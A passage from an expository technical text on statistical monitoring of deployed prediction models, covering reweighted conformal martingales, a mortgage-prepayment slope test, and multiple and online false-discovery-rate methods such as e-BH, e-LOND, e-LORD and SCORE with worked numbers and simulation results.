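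The remedy is to reweight the stored scores to match the new mix of patients. If patients under 40 rise from 20% to 40% of the total, their stored scores get a weight of 2 and the others get 0.75. The monitor ranks each new score against this weighted sample and bets on the rank as before. In practice, the weights are estimates from a classifier that distinguishes old inputs from new ones.

Reweighting can't help if the new patients are much older than any in the sample, or if a new microbe makes sepsis more common in children. In either case the ranks stop being uniform and the wealth can grow. Reweighting starts when a second martingale, which uses only the inputs, detects a change. If the wealth grows and the second martingale has also detected a change, the inputs have probably moved too far for reweighting to correct. If it hasn't, the relation between inputs and outcomes has probably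 changed.

The experiments in *WATCH* included three datasets, on medical spending, bicycle hire and superconductors, in which the inputs shifted but the model's 90% prediction intervals still covered at least 90% of outcomes. The standard martingale raised unnecessary alarms on all three, and the reweighted one avoided them. On mildly corrupted photographs, reweighting cut the average number of unnecessary alarms from 34.3 to 12.2, while missed alarms rose slightly, from 5.9 to 6.6. On the most heavily corrupted photographs, it shortened the average delay before an alarm from 170 to 130 images. *WATCH* classed these shifts as mild or harmful by the level of corruption, not by how much accuracy the model lost.

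They also simulated changes in the relation between inputs and outcomes. With a 1% lifetime limit on false alarms, the reweighted martingale took between 121 and 183 observations on average to detect the change, and the betting test of Podkopaev and Ramdas took between 514 and 985. They set the betting test's tolerance to zero, so a deliberate allowance for misfit does not explain the gap. Under an average run length guarantee, the gap was much smaller: the martingale took 104 to 150 observations and the betting test took 107 to 224.

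This method tolerates only changes in the inputs, and it tolerates any such change that it can adjust for, even one with serious consequences. Even a tiny, harmless change in the relation between inputs and outcomes violates the null hypothesis.

### Which mortgages, not how many

Xu (2026), in *Which Loans, Not How Many*, fixed a tolerance in advance and applied it to many years of data on home loans from Freddie Mac, an American mortgage company. Borrowers often repay early, especially when interest rates fall and they can refinance. Investors use models to predict each loan's chance of prepayment in a given month. When prepayments surge, cheap credit may have raised every borrower's chance alike, or the model's scores may no longer separate borrowers who prepay from those who don't. Adjusting the overall level of the predictions fixes the first problem, but the second calls for a review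 of the model.

Xu describes both with one equation:

true log-odds of prepayment = α + β × (log-odds predicted by the model).

The level α is 0 and the slope β is 1 if the model is right. A refinancing wave raises α, and a loss of discriminating power lowers β.

To test β without knowing α, the monitor takes the number of prepayments in the month as given and uses only which loans prepaid. Suppose two loans have predicted odds of 0.04 and 0.01, and exactly one prepays. With a slope of 1, the chance that it is the first is 0.04/(0.04 + 0.01) = 80%. If a refinancing wave triples both odds, the chance is 0.12/(0.12 + 0.03), which is still 80%. If the slope falls to 0.5, the odds become their square roots, 0.2 and 0.1, and the chance drops to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.1), or 67%.

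This gives a fair bet. A gambler who expects a slope of 0.5 receives 0.67/0.80 = 0.83 if the first loan prepays and 0.33/0.20 = 1.67 if the second does. If the slope is 1, the expected payoff is 0.8 × 0.83 + 0.2 × 1.67 = 1, whatever the level. α cancels for any number of loans because it multiplies the odds of every group of m loans by the same amount. Multiplying the monthly payoffs together tests whether the slope ever falls below a chosen boundary, and limits the lifetime chance of a false alarm to 5%.

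The data covered 1.3 million loans and ran to 2025. Xu followed a maintained model, retrained every January on the previous ten years, and frozen models, each fitted in a particular year and never retrained. Each month's check used 20,000 loans. The maintained model's slope was only 0.759 in the reference period, 2001 to 2003, so testing for a perfect slope would have been pointless. Before downloading the loan data, Xu registered a tolerance of 0.10 below the reference slope, which put the boundary at 0.646 after allowing for sampling error. The tolerance for the level was also 0.10 in either direction, or about 10% in the odds.

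A third monitor looked for any change in the slope, with no tolerance. It started a new confidence sequence for the slope each month and raised an alarm when no value was in all of them. The table shows the first alarms from January 2016 to August 2025, a period whose data Xu had held back until the analysis was set.

| What the monitor tests | Maintained model | Model frozen in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
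| Level outside the tolerance | January 2018 | January 2018 |
| Slope below 0.646 | No alarm | No alarm |
| Any change in slope | August 2019, upward | April 2018, downward |

The frozen model illustrates what a tolerance does. Its slope over the whole period was 0.760, far enough above the boundary that the slope test correctly raised no alarm. The monitor without a tolerance still detected a decline. That monitor is guaranteed to average only 20 months between false alarms, but in simulations with a constant slope, fewer than 2% of runs of this length produced one, so the decline is probably real. The maintained model's alarm is harder to interpret because it signalled an increase, yet the average slope was lower after the alarm (0.927) than before it (0.954).

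The level alarm distinguished less well between the two models, since its statistic was above the threshold in about 60% of the months for both. In the earlier period, from 2004 to 2015, it went off for all six models that Xu followed, and for four of them in the very first month. In the same period the slope test raised one alarm, for a simpler statistical model, and a version of the test that allowed a curved relation between predicted and true log-odds raised none. The level test assumes a slope of 1, so a wrong slope can also look like a wrong level. A tolerance of 0.10 may also be too tight for mortgage prepayments.

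The AUC, a common industry measure, gave a misleading picture of these models. It is the chance that a randomly chosen loan that prepaid had a higher score than a randomly chosen loan that didn't. The AUC moved up and down every month, but Xu found that a constant slope reproduced 78% of its variance for the maintained model up to 2015 and 70% afterward. An operator who responded to each dip would mostly have been responding to chance and changes in the mix of loans.

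Several registered predictions failed. Xu expected a slope alarm for the frozen model after 2015, but none came. Xu also chose the table's slope test as the primary one only after seeing the results, though the originally registered test gave no alarm for either model in that period. In simulations where the slope fell to 0.55, the registered test with a recalibrated threshold took a median of 45 months to respond, while a CUSUM of the scores took 16. But the CUSUM also raised alarms in 81% of runs where only the level changed, and in nearly all runs where the slope fell to 0.85 or 0.70, both within tolerance.

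### When the tolerated error is the dangerous one

In the mortgage data, the pooled slope also doesn't show how the model's error varies with loan age. Between 2011 and 2015, the maintained model's slope was 0.762 for loans made in 2006 and 2007 but 1.103 for loans made from 1999 to 2001. Errors for loans of different ages can offset each other, so the pooled slope can be within tolerance even when the model fits both groups poorly.

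This can be disastrous if the hidden cases are the ones that matter most. Suppose the earlier guardrail, which predicts a 1% chance of harm for every request, handles 10,000 requests a day. Ten of them are of a rare kind whose true chance of harm is 40%. The overall rate of harm rises only from 1% to 1.04%, which any reasonable tolerance would allow, but the rare kind now causes about four harmful events a day instead of one every ten days.

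The form of the tolerance also matters. Kurečka and colleagues tested fixed tolerances, which add and subtract the same amount for every probability, and proportional tolerances, which scale each probability up and down. If the model gives a catastrophe a probability of 0.1%, a fixed tolerance of five percentage points allows any rate up to 5.1%, about 50 times the prediction. A proportional tolerance of 5% allows at most 0.105%. If the true rate is 1%, a monitor with the proportional tolerance could detect the error after about 340 observations, but one with the fixed tolerance would probably never detect it.

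People usually defend tolerances by saying that an operator can set them according to the consequences of a misfit. Choi advises choosing the tolerated shift and the actionable one according to what would justify a costly intervention. A risk monitor can do this by weighting the loss. Suppose harm from the guardrail's rare requests is 100 times as bad as other harm, so the operator assigns it a loss of 1 and other harm a loss of 0.01. The hidden error, which raised the number of harmful events by only 4%, now raises the expected loss to about 4.5 times the predicted value. An operator who tolerates a 50% increase in expected loss would no longer overlook it.

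Deciding how much misfit deserves an alarm requires an estimate of the costs, and choosing a convenient statistical unit doesn't provide one. Xu found that evidence of a low slope added almost nothing to what the level already showed about the model's errors on the loans most likely to prepay. Xu did not calculate the effect on investors' cash flows, so the study doesn't show whether a tolerance of 0.10 made financial sense.

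Weighting misfit by the harm it causes doesn't create evidence about rare events. If an operator accepts one catastrophe in 100,000 uses and the true rate is one in 10,000, even the ideal bet needs about 33,000 uses to reach a wealth of 100. By then, about three catastrophes will have happened. An exact test of the same rate would be no faster, so in this case the delay comes from the rarity of the event, not the tolerance.

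If the operator can recognise the dangerous cases beforehand, a separate limit for them works much better. A gambler who bets only on the guardrail's rare requests, and expects the true 40% rate of harm, needs about four such requests to reach a wealth of 100. With ten of these requests a day, that takes less than half a day.

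## Many checks running at once

Setting a separate limit for every dangerous kind of case soon produces a long list of checks. Suppose an operator runs 200 of them on different parts of a model, such as kinds of request, forecast horizons and groups of users. Each check receives 1,000 observations a day, has an average run length of 100,000 observations and restarts after an alarm. A single check gives at most about one false alarm every 100 days, but all 200 can give up to about two a day.

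Whether two false alarms a day are tolerable depends on how many real faults the checks find. They are a minor nuisance if the system raises forty alarms a day, but if it finds only one real fault a month, people will learn to ignore it. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, point out that setting an average run length for each stream controls only the average number of false alarms across all the streams, and only roughly. They suggest that limiting the proportion of detections that are false may be more useful in practice.

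### Counting false reports

Statisticians use several error rates when they test a family of hypotheses together. The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false report. The per-family error rate is the expected number of false reports. The false discovery rate, or FDR, is the expected share of reports that are false, counted as zero when there are no reports.

If a system always reports 19 real faults and one false one, its family-wise error rate is 100%, its per-family error rate is 1 and its FDR is 5%. An FDR limit suits reports that go to engineers, who can accept spending a twentieth of their time on false ones. Limits on the other two rates are stricter and suit reports that trigger drastic action. If the whole model is sound, every report is false. The false share is then 1 if there are any reports and 0 if there are none, so the FDR equals the family-wise error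 rate.

Bonferroni's method divides the allowance α equally among K checks, as in the earlier division of 5% among 36,500 tests. A check then reports a problem only if its p-value is at most α/K, or its e-value is at least K/α. The expected number of false reports is at most K × α/K = α, regardless of how the checks depend on one another, so the family-wise error rate is also at most α.

In 1995 Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed a less strict method that controls the false discovery rate (FDR). For K checks, it sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most αk/K, and reports the first k checks. With 200 checks and α = 5%, a single report must have a p-value of at most 0.00025, but if there are 20 reports, each can have a p-value as high as 0.005.

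Their proof assumed independent p-values, as *A Uniform Improvement of the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure via e-Closure* (2026) notes. Checks on one model are rarely independent, because they use overlapping data. The delivery company might check its forecasts for all deliveries, for those in the rain and for those on Mondays. Bad traffic on a rainy Monday would affect all three checks.

Dependence between checks can break the guarantee. Suppose two checks run on a sound model with α = 5%. The method reports both if both p-values are at most 5%. Otherwise, it reports a check only if its p-value is at most 2.5%. Suppose also that the two p-values are never both below 2.5%, but whenever one lies between 2.5% and 5%, so does the other. A false report then occurs if the first p-value is below 2.5%, if the second is, or if both lie between 2.5% and 5%. These cases don't overlap and each has a 2.5%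 chance, so the total chance of a false report is 7.5%.

The method still works under some kinds of positive dependence, but *Hypothesis testing with e-values* warns that these are often hard to verify. Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli showed that dividing α by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K makes the method work under every kind of dependence. The divisor is 1.5 for two checks, which is exactly enough to fix the example, and about 5.9 for 200.

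### What e-values add

The average of the K e-values is itself an e-value for the hypothesis that every part of the model is sound, however the e-values depend on each other. If all K hypotheses are true, each e-value has an expected value of at most 1, and so does their average, because the expected value of a sum is always the sum of the expected values.

The e-BH procedure, which adapts the Benjamini–Hochberg method to e-values, relies on the same fact. It sorts the e-values from largest to smallest, finds the largest k for which the kth e-value is at least K/(αk), and reports the checks with the k largest e-values. The table shows e-BH applied to ten checks with α = 5%.

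| Rank k | E-value | Bonferroni threshold | e-BH threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130 | 200 | 200 |
| 2 | 110 | 200 | 100 |
| 3 | 80 | 200 | 67 |
| 4 | 3 | 200 | 50 |
| 5 to 10 | 1 each | 200 | 40 down to 20 |

Bonferroni's method reports nothing because no e-value reaches 200. The third-largest e-value is the last to reach its e-BH threshold, so e-BH reports the top three, including the 130. The average of all ten is 32.9, which is above 20, so it justifies one overall alarm at the 5% level.

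The proof that e-BH controls the FDR is short and does not require the checks to be independent. If e-BH reports R checks, each of them has an e-value E of at least K/(αR), so 1/R is at most αE/K. Each false report adds 1/R to the false share, so the false share is at most α/K times the sum of the e-values of the sound checks. That sum has an expected value of at most K, so the FDR is at most α.

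Averaging is robust to dependence between the checks, but if the ten checks really are independent, multiplying their e-values gives about 3.4 million instead of 32.9. Without independence, no rule that treats all checks alike can turn these ten values into more than their average and still guarantee a valid e-value. Suppose a rule turned them into 40. The checks could be related so that, with probability 1/32.9, they receive the ten values in random order, and otherwise they all receive 0. Each check's value would then have an expected value of 1, so it would be a valid e-value, but the rule's result would have an expected value of at least 40/32.9, or about 1.2, which is above the limit of 1.

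Xu, Fischer and Ramdas (2025), in *Bringing closure to FDR control*, improved e-BH without further assumptions. Their closed e-BH accepts a list of reports only if, for every group of checks that might be the sound ones, the share of false reports would be at most α times the group's average e-value. This bound holds for the group that really is sound, so taking expected values again limits the FDR to α.

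With three checks, α = 5% and e-values of 60, 39 and 11, closed e-BH reports all three. Ordinary e-BH reports the first two, because its threshold for two reports is 30, although Xu and colleagues write that it reports only the first. In the ten-check example the closed method adds no reports, because a fourth would need an e-value of at least 5. A similar refinement of Bonferroni's method uses the lowest average e-value among all groups of checks that include the one being tested. For the check with an e-value of 130, that average is 17.4, below the required 20.

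An operator can also favour some checks by choosing weights in advance that average 1 and multiplying each check's e-value by its weight. If a check on dangerous requests gets a weight of 5.5 and the other nine get 0.5, that check needs an e-value of about 36 to be reported alone, and each of the others needs 400. The FDR guarantee still holds because the expected weighted sum over the sound checks is still at most K.

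### No average run length with a fixed false discovery rate

So far each check has had one e-value, but a monitor recalculates its statistics after every observation, and someone decides when to act on them. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2026), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, prove that in this setting, any system with a finite average run length has a worst-case FDR of 1.

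Even if no part of the model ever changes, a finite average run length makes an eventual false alarm certain. If the operator stops at that first alarm, everything reported at that moment is false, so the false share is 1 in every run. The family-wise error rate is also 1, because every run contains a false alarm. Lengthening the average run from 10,000 observations to 10 million only delays the false alarm.

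Limiting the FDR at each fixed time doesn't resolve the conflict. *Sequential Change Point Detection with FDR Control in Reconfigurable Sensor Networks* (2025) proposes SHEREF, which does this by dividing each Shiryaev–Roberts total by the time t and applying e-BH to the ratios. While nothing has changed, the expected total is at most t, so the ratio is a valid e-value at any time chosen in advance. It may not be valid at the first alarm, because the time of that alarm depends on the data.

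An operator who wants an ordinary FDR limit at every stopping time cannot also have a finite average run length. Applying e-BH to e-processes, such as the totals of the weighted recursion, gives that limit. If nothing changes, the chance of ever making a report is then at most α. But the evidence needed to detect a late fault grows with the age of the monitor, as it does for a single check with a lifetime limit.

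### Error over patience

Dandapanthula and Ramdas propose a compromise that allows more error the longer the monitoring is expected to last. They define the error over patience as

the largest possible value of (error rate at time τ) / (expected value of τ),

over all changepoints and all stopping times τ with a finite expected value. The error rate can be any of the three above. If the error over patience is at most α, then the error rate is at most α × B for every stopping rule with an expected duration of at most B. To keep the error rate below a budget q, the operator sets α = q/B.

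The method applies e-BH directly to e-detectors, and the proof is almost identical to the one for e-values. Each sound check's statistic has an expected value of at most E[τ] instead of 1, so the FDR is at most α × E[τ].

Suppose the operator of the 200 checks works in rounds of at most 30 days, or 30,000 observations per check, and wants an FDR of at most 5% in each round. Then α = 0.05/30,000, or one in 600,000. A check reported alone needs a Shiryaev–Roberts total of at least 200 × 600,000 = 120 million, while 20 checks reported together each need at least 6 million. If nothing changes and the monitor runs without restarting, the first false report from any of the checks takes at least 600 days on average, instead of half a day.

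Real faults take a little longer to detect. For 90% intervals that miss 20% of the time, the detection-time formula gives about 419 observations for a single fault, compared with 259 at the original threshold of 100,000, a difference of about four hours of data. If 20 such faults begin together, detection takes roughly 350 observations.

The guarantee covers only one report in each round, so up to one in twenty rounds with no real fault may still produce a false report. It applies to the checks above the threshold at the time of reporting, not to a running list of every check that has ever exceeded it. An FDR limit also allows false reports to arrive sooner when there are true ones alongside them. With 19 real faults, the guaranteed average wait for the first false report falls from 600 days to 30.

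Each reported fault lowers the evidence that other checks need to report one, which can be harmful. Once 19 checks have reported faults in minor formatting predictions, for example, a check on dangerous requests needs only a twentieth of the evidence it would need if no other check had reported a fault. If its report shuts the system down, it should have its own limit or use Bonferroni's threshold, which doesn't depend on the other checks' results.

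### What happened in simulations

Dandapanthula and Ramdas simulated 100 independent streams of normal data for 400 observations, with an error budget of 5%. In some runs nothing changed, and in others the mean of 50 streams rose by half a standard deviation at observation 101. Each run ended at the first report. The table shows averages over 3,000 runs.

| Method | FDR, no changes | FDR, 50 changes | Faults correctly named, 50 changes |
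|---|---|---|---|
| e-BH on e-detectors | 2.7% | 0.3% | 2.1 |
| Bonferroni on e-detectors | 2.7% | 0.3% | 1.1 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg on CUSUM p-values | 91% | 62% | 1.2 |
| The same, adjusted for 400 looks | 0.4% | 0.5% | 1.8 |
| Bayesian method | 95% | 69% | 0.4 |

In sound runs, the unadjusted p-value method had an FDR close to 5% at each of the planned times 100, 200 and 400, as guaranteed. But when the run ended at the first report, that report was false 91% of the time. Dividing the 5% among all 400 looks fixed this but slowed the response. The adjusted method took about 38 observations to report after the change, compared with 29 for e-BH.

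The Bayesian method's guarantee holds on average over a prior for the changepoints, which gives each stream an even chance of changing at some point. When the simulated changes followed that prior, its FDR was 3.8% and it reported changes about twice as fast as e-BH. When nothing changed, almost every run ended in a false report. The extra speed is useful to an operator who trusts the prior, but few operators know how often their model's parts will fail.

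First reports usually flag only one or two faults, so another experiment measured how long each method took to flag 80% of the changed streams at once. With 10 changed streams out of 100, e-BH took 85 observations and Bonferroni's method took 104. With 50 changed streams, e-BH took 77 and Bonferroni's method took 112. A hundred separate Shiryaev–Roberts charts, with no correction for their number, took 61 observations with 10 changed streams and 68 with 50, but they gave a false report in 97% of the runs without a change, compared with 3% for the two corrected methods.

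e-BH also outperformed Bonferroni's method on heavy-tailed data, including streams with a correlation of 0.5. In these simulations, the bets used only the sign of each observation, so a single extreme value couldn't create much evidence. These results support e-BH when each bet is fair, but the simulations didn't include badly specified bets.

### One overall alarm or a list of faults

If the operator only needs to know that something has gone wrong, an overall alarm can sound when the average of all the e-detectors reaches 1/α. This alarm never comes later than the first e-BH report at the same α, because k e-detectors with values of at least K/(αk) are enough by themselves to bring the average up to 1/α. Using both therefore adds no false alarms while the whole model is sound.

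The overall alarm helps most when many parts of a model go slightly wrong together. Dandapanthula and Ramdas compared methods on 50 independent streams, setting each method's threshold to give an average run length of about 1,000. When 5 streams shifted by 0.4 standard deviations, e-BH took 44 observations to raise its first alarm and Sum-CUSUM took 37. When 25 streams shifted, e-BH took 27 and Sum-CUSUM took 8.

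Sum-CUSUM adds up the logarithms of the streams' CUSUM statistics, which is equivalent to multiplying their evidence. Its threshold came from simulations in which the streams were independent. When real checks use overlapping data, one unusual day, such as a wet Monday, could raise many of the statistics at once, and the same threshold would probably give false alarms much more often. Averaging the e-detectors builds up evidence more slowly but doesn't require the streams to be independent.

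No overall method is best for every fault. Halme and Koivunen spread a change of fixed total strength over 1, 25, 50 or all 100 streams. Methods designed for changes in a few streams detected the change fastest when it affected only one stream, but lost that advantage as more streams changed. Another method, which estimates all the shifts jointly and shrinks the estimates, improved as more streams changed.

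Naming the faulty parts takes longer because the evidence has to come from the part itself. To see why, compare a situation in which streams A and B both change with one in which only B changes. Stream B looks the same in both, so if the streams are independent, only data from A can justify reporting A. Dandapanthula and Ramdas turn this comparison into a lower bound for normal data. For very small α, any method with an error over patience of at most α needs about

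2 × ln(1/α) / μ²

observations to identify a shift of μ standard deviations in the worst case. Both e-BH and Bonferroni's method achieve this. For the 100-stream experiments the formula gives 72 observations, not far below the 77 to 85 that e-BH took to name 80% of the faults. The number of streams doesn't appear in the formula because its effect becomes negligible as α shrinks, although it clearly mattered at the level they simulated.

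### When other streams reveal too much

All these guarantees allow any dependence between the checks, but they require each bet to be fair given everything the operator has seen, including the other streams. A bet that is fair given only its own stream's past may not meet this requirement.

Suppose a check uses the earlier bet on missed intervals, which doubles the wealth after a miss, and a second stream reveals each of the first stream's outcomes one day early. The operator stops after the first day unless the second day will bring a miss, in which case the operator stops after the second. The expected wealth at stopping is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1, so the stopped wealth is not an e-value, whose expected value can be at most 1. One real stream rarely predicts another this well, but a storm often reaches one weather station a day before another.

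A check that raises an alarm when its own wealth reaches 1/α avoids this problem, because watching another stream doesn't change the path of its wealth. The problem arises if other streams influence when a check reports, as in e-BH, where one check's evidence can lower the threshold for another.

Using extra information to decide when to stop can also invalidate a test on a single stream. Choe and Ramdas (2024), in *Combining Evidence Across Filtrations*, ran a conformal test martingale on simulated coin tosses that came up 1 with a constant probability of 30%. The martingale is valid if the decision to stop depends only on its p-values, but they stopped it when the tosses first showed five zeros in a row. Over 10,000 simulations, its average value when stopped was 1.39. Because the tosses were exchangeable, the average should have been at most 1.

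Choe and Ramdas prove that functions called adjusters repair such a process. An adjuster discounts the highest wealth so far, and the result is an e-process even for someone with the extra information. It can then go into an average or into e-BH. One adjuster turns a peak of x into

(x − 1 − ln x) / (ln x)²,

so a peak of 10,000 becomes 118.

Many checks don't need this discount. If the model uses the records of all streams to make each one-step-ahead forecast, and its forecasts are correct, then every bet on them is fair given those records. The operator has to be more careful with conformal checks and with models that forecast each stream from its own history alone.

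## New checks that keep arriving

Bonferroni's method and e-BH, as described so far, require the total number of checks. In practice the list often grows while the model is in use. For example, an engineer at the delivery company reads complaints from one district and adds a check for it. A month later the company buys electric vans, and someone adds a check for those. *Improving online FDR procedures via online analogs of e-closure and compound e-values* (Xu, Fischer and Ramdas, 2026) mentions language-model agents that propose a hypothesis, test it and use the result to propose the next.

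When new checks keep arriving, statisticians call the problem online multiple testing. *Online multiple hypothesis testing* (Robertson, Wason and Ramdas, 2022) reviews the setting in which hypotheses arrive one by one and the analyst decides on each before seeing the next, using the evidence against it and the earlier decisions.

Each new check tests a different claim and brings its own chance of a false report. Evidence about one district, for example, is of little use for judging electric vans. When following a single hypothesis over time, by contrast, each new observation adds evidence about the same claim, and one bet can run forever.

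### A budget that discoveries refill

The simplest rule is alpha-spending. The operator starts with an allowance of, say, 5%, and each check permanently uses up part of it. Levels of 2.5%, 1.25% and so on never add up to more than 5%, so the chance of any false report stays below 5%.

In *Alpha-Investing*, Foster and Stine (2008) restore part of the error budget when a test reports a fault. In the version in *Generalized Alpha Investing* (2013), a test at level a reduces the budget by a/(1 − a) if it reports no fault and adds up to α if it does. Suppose α and the starting budget are both 0.05 and every test is at the 1% level. Each test that reports no fault uses 0.0101, so after four of them only 0.0096 is left, too little for a fifth. Reporting a fault adds up to 0.05, enough for almost five more tests.

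*Cost-aware Generalized α-investing for Multiple Hypothesis Testing* (2022) works out when the budget grows or shrinks on average. In this example, it grows only if a test has more than about a 17% chance of reporting a fault. A test on a sound part of the model has a 1% chance, so a monitor that keeps testing a sound model uses up its budget, an outcome known as alpha-death.

Alpha-investing limits mFDR, the expected number of false reports divided by the expected number of reports. *Online Rules for Control of False Discovery Rate and False Discovery Exceedance* (2016) warns that mFDR can differ greatly from the false discovery rate (FDR). Suppose half of all runs produce a single false report and the other half produce 99 correct ones. The FDR is 50%, but the mFDR is only about 1% because it pools reports across runs. An operator who runs one monitor doesn't benefit from the correct reports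 in other runs.

The LORD methods limit the FDR itself. In the LORD++ version, the levels of all tests so far may add up to at most α times the number of reports, or α before the first report. With α = 0.05, ten reports allow a total of 0.5. Each report adds to the levels of the checks that follow.

*SAFFRON* (2018) deducts from the false-alarm budget only when a check's p-value is above a cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.5, it deducts twice the usual amount. If there is no fault to find, the p-value is above 0.5 half the time, so the average deduction is the usual amount. If there is a clear fault, the p-value is usually below the cutoff and nothing is deducted, which leaves more of the budget for later checks when faults are common.

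*e-GAI* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) states that the guarantees of LORD++ and SAFFRON hold only when the p-values are independent or have a particular kind of positive dependence. In the paper's simulations with 500 correlated observations, SAFFRON's FDR went far above its limit.

### How e-LOND works

Xu and Ramdas (2023), in *Online multiple testing with e-values*, proposed a method called e-LOND that allows any dependence between the checks. Before the first check, the operator chooses α and a list of weights γ₁, γ₂, … that add up to at most 1. The operator reports check t if its e-value reaches 1/αₜ, where

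αₜ = α × γₜ × (1 + number of earlier reports).

With α = 5% and γₜ = 1/(t(t + 1)), the 100th weight is 1/10,100, so the 100th check needs an e-value of 20 × 10,100 = 202,000 if there are no earlier reports. If there are nine, it needs a tenth of that, 20,200.

| Check | E-value needed, no earlier reports | E-value needed, nine earlier reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | – |
| 10 | 2,200 | 220 |
| 100 | 202,000 | 20,200 |
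| 1,000 | 20 million | 2 million |
| 10,000 | 2 billion | 200 million |

To see why this limits the FDR, suppose the operator reports a sound check i with e-value Eᵢ after R earlier reports. From then on there are at least R + 1 reports, so this one adds at most 1/(R + 1) to the false share. Since αᵢ × Eᵢ is at least 1, the addition is no more than

αᵢ × Eᵢ / (R + 1) = α × γᵢ × Eᵢ.

The false share is therefore at most α times the weighted sum of the sound checks' e-values, so the FDR is at most α by the same argument as for e-BH.

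The bound is the same at every moment, and it also covers the highest false share the monitor ever reaches. *An online generalization of the (e-)Benjamini-Hochberg procedure* (Fischer, Xu and Ramdas, 2026) proves this stronger guarantee, which holds even if the operator uses the results to decide when to stop. If the whole model is sound, the chance of ever making a false report is at most α.

For p-values, r-LOND also allows any dependence, but it needs the same kind of divisor as Benjamini and Yekutieli's correction, about 5.2 at the 100th check. Xu and Ramdas simulated 1,000 hypotheses with correlated data between neighbours, and e-LOND found more faults than r-LOND throughout. e-LOND also found more faults than a form of LORD that ignores results from dependent checks, once the dependence extended over roughly 150 to 250 neighbours.

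### Checks that collect their own data over time

Each new check can itself be a bet that runs for as long as necessary, a setup that Xu and Ramdas call doubly sequential. The operator sets the threshold when the check opens, based on the number of reports so far, and reports the check if the bet's wealth reaches it. The wealth of a valid bet at a stopping time is an e-value, so the proof still holds, and many checks can be open at once.

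*Online error control for platform trials* (2022), on clinical trials that add new treatments over time, notes that testing a hypothesis repeatedly requires knowing its significance level in advance. *Online control of the False Discovery Rate in group-sequential platform trials* (2021) combines online testing with trials that can stop early for success or futility.

A long quiet period harms running bets less than the table suggests, because their wealth grows exponentially once there is a fault. If 90% intervals miss 20% of the time, the first check needs about 83 observations to detect the fault, the 100th about 275 and the 10,000th about 480. Nine earlier reports reduce the number needed by about 52.

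A check with limited data may never reach its threshold, though. In the earlier example, 20 misses in 100 intervals gave a wealth of 85. That is enough for the first check but not for the second, which needs 120 if the first found nothing. The 100th check would need 2,020 even if all 99 earlier checks had led to reports.

The slowly shrinking weights used earlier for late start times also help with late checks. They raise the threshold for the first check from 40 to 54 but lower the threshold for the 10,000th from 2 billion to about 25 million. As with start times, if the weights never increase, the weight for check t can't exceed 1/t, so the threshold for check t is at least 20t when there are no earlier reports.

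### Forgetting old results

Early discoveries make later ones easier to report, which can hide a run of false reports. After 950 correct reports, the next 50 could all be false and the overall false share would still be 5%. *Online control of the false discovery rate with decaying memory* (2017) calls this piggybacking. It simulated 2,000 tests with many real effects in the first half and few in the second. After the change, LORD++ made a burst of false discoveries. A version that discounts old discoveries by 1% per test, so that each counts for half as much after 69 tests, smoothed out most of the burst but detected fewer of the real effects in the second half.

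To prevent alpha-death, a method has to forget old costs as well as old discoveries. *Online false discovery rate control for anomaly detection in time series* (2021), which calls alpha-death the biggest practical problem in its field, develops such rules. Suppose the monitor spends 0.0005 on every check and discounts past spending by 1% per check. The discounted total never exceeds

0.0005 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) = 0.05,

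so the monitor can go on forever with a p-value threshold of 0.0005. The price is about one false report in every 2,000 checks of a sound model, and so no lifetime limit. The guarantee applies to a smoothed, discounted false share, which keeps one false report among sound checks from counting as 100%.

### Getting more from the same budget

Methods published in 2025 and 2026 report more faults than e-LOND by spending the allowance differently or by recovering evidence that e-LOND wastes. In e-LORD, from Zhang and colleagues, the level is

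αₜ = ωₜ × (budget left) × (1 + number of earlier reports),

where ωₜ is the fraction of the remaining budget that check t uses up. The fraction rises after a quiet check and falls after a report. A companion method, e-SAFFRON, charges nothing for checks with strong enough evidence. In simulations with correlated data, both detected far more than e-LOND.

Since e-LOND is a special case of e-LORD, the gain comes from how e-LORD spreads the budget. With the settings from the simulations, the 100th check needs an e-value of about 5,400 if there have been no reports, compared with 202,000 in the table. But the 1,000th needs 45 million, and the 10,000th about 10⁴⁷, so these settings suit a stream whose length is roughly known. Zhang and colleagues also offer a version that forgets old reports, but it sets the same thresholds as e-LORD when there are no reports to forget, so it can't help if nothing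 has been reported since the start.

*SCORE* (Kuang, Gang and Xia, 2026) makes use of evidence beyond the threshold. If the threshold is 40, e-LOND treats e-values of 41 and 4,000 alike. SCORE calculates αₜ × Eₜ, which is 1 at the threshold, and makes any excess over 1 available to later tests, up to the amount the test used. The first check in the example has a level of 0.025, so an e-value of 41 gives 1.025. The excess is enough to restore the full amount, so the second check needs an e-value of 40 instead of 60. A more aggressive version, SCORE+, also reduces the amount counted as used by all earlier tests whenever a new report arrives. In simulations, SCORE detected moderately more than the methods it builds on, and SCORE+ had the largest gains.

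Xu and colleagues improve e-LOND in two ways. Closed e-LOND considers every group of checks that might be the sound ones, as closed e-BH does for a fixed list. Donation e-LOND passes unused evidence from earlier checks to the new one. Both beat e-LOND in simulations of 200 correlated hypotheses, and the closed version did better as faults became more common. But with 3,000 hypotheses, the closed version took roughly an hour, while the donation version took milliseconds.

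The table shows results on real data. The taxi data are half-hourly passenger counts in New York, with five known unusual periods, including Thanksgiving and a snowstorm. The yeast data come from 417,026 tests of how chemicals affect the growth of different strains.

| Method | Dependence allowed | Reports | Reports from the comparison method |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-LORD | E-values fair given earlier decisions | 47 (taxi) | 33 (e-LOND) |
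| e-SAFFRON | E-values fair given earlier decisions | 46 (taxi) | 33 (e-LOND) |
| SCORE-LORD | E-values fair given earlier results | 28,808 (yeast) | 25,954 (e-LORD) |
| SCORE+-LORD | As above, plus a form of positive dependence | 44,210 (yeast) | 25,954 (e-LORD) |
| Closed e-LOND | Any | 10 (taxi, unusual periods only) | 8 (e-LOND) |
| Donation e-LOND | Any | 16 (taxi, unusual periods only) | 8 (e-LOND) |

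The condition in the first three rows fails if two checks score the same forecasts. Once the first check has led to a report, the second probably has a high e-value too, so its expected e-value given the first result is above 1. SCORE+ also requires that a high e-value for a sound check must not tend to come with fewer reports overall. Independent e-values and suitable thresholds guarantee this, but independence is doubtful for yeast tests that share strains and chemicals.

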